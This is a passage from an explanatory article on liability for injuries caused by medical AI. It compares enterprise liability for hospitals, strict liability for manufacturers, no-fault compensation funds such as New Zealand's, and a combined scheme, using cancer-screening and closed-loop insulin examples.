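Under enterprise liability, the organisation pays for injuries that happen in its care, so the patient doesn't have to work out which employee or contractor was at fault. The version Price and Cohen proposed would still require someone to have been negligent. A stricter version would also cover the insulin error that no competent nurse could have noticed.

This proposal puts pressure on the hospital, which sets the workload, chooses the software and can compare hundreds of the software's outputs with what later happened to patients. It is also the only proposal that gives much value to correct overrides. Each correct override may save the hospital a claim, so the hospital has a financial reason to give nurses enough time to notice problems such as an uneaten meal.

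Enterprise liability could also reduce clinicians' independence. A hospital that has paid $1 million because a radiologist rejected a correct AI flag may order everyone to follow every flag. The Clinton administration considered enterprise liability for healthcare in 1993, and doctors' groups opposed it partly because they feared this kind of control. Small hospitals might not buy AI at all, since one large claim could cost more than the software saves in a decade.

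Hospitals want developers to take more of the burden, partly because the "black box" nature of many systems can make flaws hard to find, according to Bettelheim. This is a good reason for developers to share their data, but only the hospital knows its own staffing and machines. In a 2026 response to the US health department, the American Hospital Association asked it to remove regulatory barriers to AI and avoid redundant policies, but also to adopt policies for safe use.

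### Strict liability for manufacturers

Manufacturers can already be liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, which lawyers call strict liability. A reform could go further and make the manufacturer pay whenever a wrong output leads to an injury. Manufacturers would then have good reason to test on more kinds of patients and machines, and to correct errors quickly after a sale. They can also spread the cost over all their customers by raising prices.

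For scans, it is hard to say which injuries the software caused. In the earlier example of 10,000 women screened, the software missed 12 cancers, including about four that readers would have found without it. At $300,000 per patient, compensating all 12 women would add $360 to the cost of each screening, and compensating four would add $120. But nobody could identify the four, because readers might have missed any of the 12 cancers without the software.

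The manufacturer would also get no credit for the 48 cancers its software flagged, some of which a radiologist might have missed. A product that saves many lives overall could still lose money on claims, and the company might withdraw it. Or it could lower the cut-off, which would send more healthy women for tests, because few of them would sue.

The case for holding the company responsible is stronger for a closed-loop system, because no clinician approves each dose. Even there, the company would need some defence if the patient had ignored repeated warnings to replace a sensor.

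Device makers have concentrated on regulation. Their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, Bettelheim reports. In its complaint about Utah's automated prescriptions, Public Citizen says clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid the same accountability. That argument supports holding companies to a standard similar to the one for clinicians, which would be a smaller change than making them pay for every error.

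### No-fault compensation

A no-fault scheme pays injured patients from a fund, whether or not anyone was at fault. New Zealand has had one for accidents since 1974. It covers injuries caused by treatment, including those from faulty equipment, and patients generally can't sue for compensation as well. The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a small tax on each dose. A levy of 50 cents on each of 10 million AI-assisted scans would raise $5 million, enough to pay 25 patients $200,000 each.

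The great advantage is that more injured patients get help. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which looked at hospital care in New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of injuries from negligence led to a malpractice claim. Many patients also seem to care more about who will help them than about which company or doctor is liable. Clinicians may be more willing to report errors if nobody is going to sue them, and those reports could help developers fix the software.

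A compensation fund still needs a rule for which injuries it covers. Sweden's patient insurance covers a missed diagnosis if an experienced specialist would have interpreted the signs correctly. If software marked a cancer too faint for any specialist to see, and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the patient might not qualify. Whoever designs a scheme for AI would have to decide whether to compare the radiologist with radiologists in general or with those who use AI.

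The biggest risk is that nobody pays more for being careless. If a developer contributes 50 cents per scan whether its program misses 10% or 30% of cancers, it saves nothing by improving the program. The fund could charge more for products with worse records, but it would need reliable data on their errors, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Regulators could also punish serious carelessness, as New Zealand still does with doctors.

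### Combining the proposals

No single proposal gives everyone a reason to take care, so a combination may work better. For example, the hospital could compensate the patient first and then recover some or all of the money from the manufacturer if the software was defective. The patient would have one obvious place to claim, and two large organisations, rather than a patient and a nurse, would argue about the cause. The clinician would still have to explain her decision to the patient and, if she had been reckless, to her regulator.

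This arrangement would fail if the manufacturer's contract made the hospital pay for defects anyway, so the AMA is right to look at indemnity clauses. The law could ban clauses that pass on the cost of a defect the hospital could not have discovered. It would also need to handle cases where both were at fault, perhaps by reducing what a hospital recovers if it ignored a warning about its own machines.

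Any such division would have to change if clinicians stopped making the decisions. TechTarget describes a 2026 article in *JAMA* predicting that AI may be ready to do many of medicine's cognitive tasks by 2030 and is likely to do them better alone than with a physician. Its authors include the head of an AI healthcare company and an investor, who have a commercial interest in the prediction. If the prediction is right, fewer and fewer cases would involve an approving clinician for a shield to protect. The doctor might answer only for choosing the system for that patient, as she does now when she prescribes a closed-loop pump. The patient would then depend much more on being able to claim from the company or the hospital.
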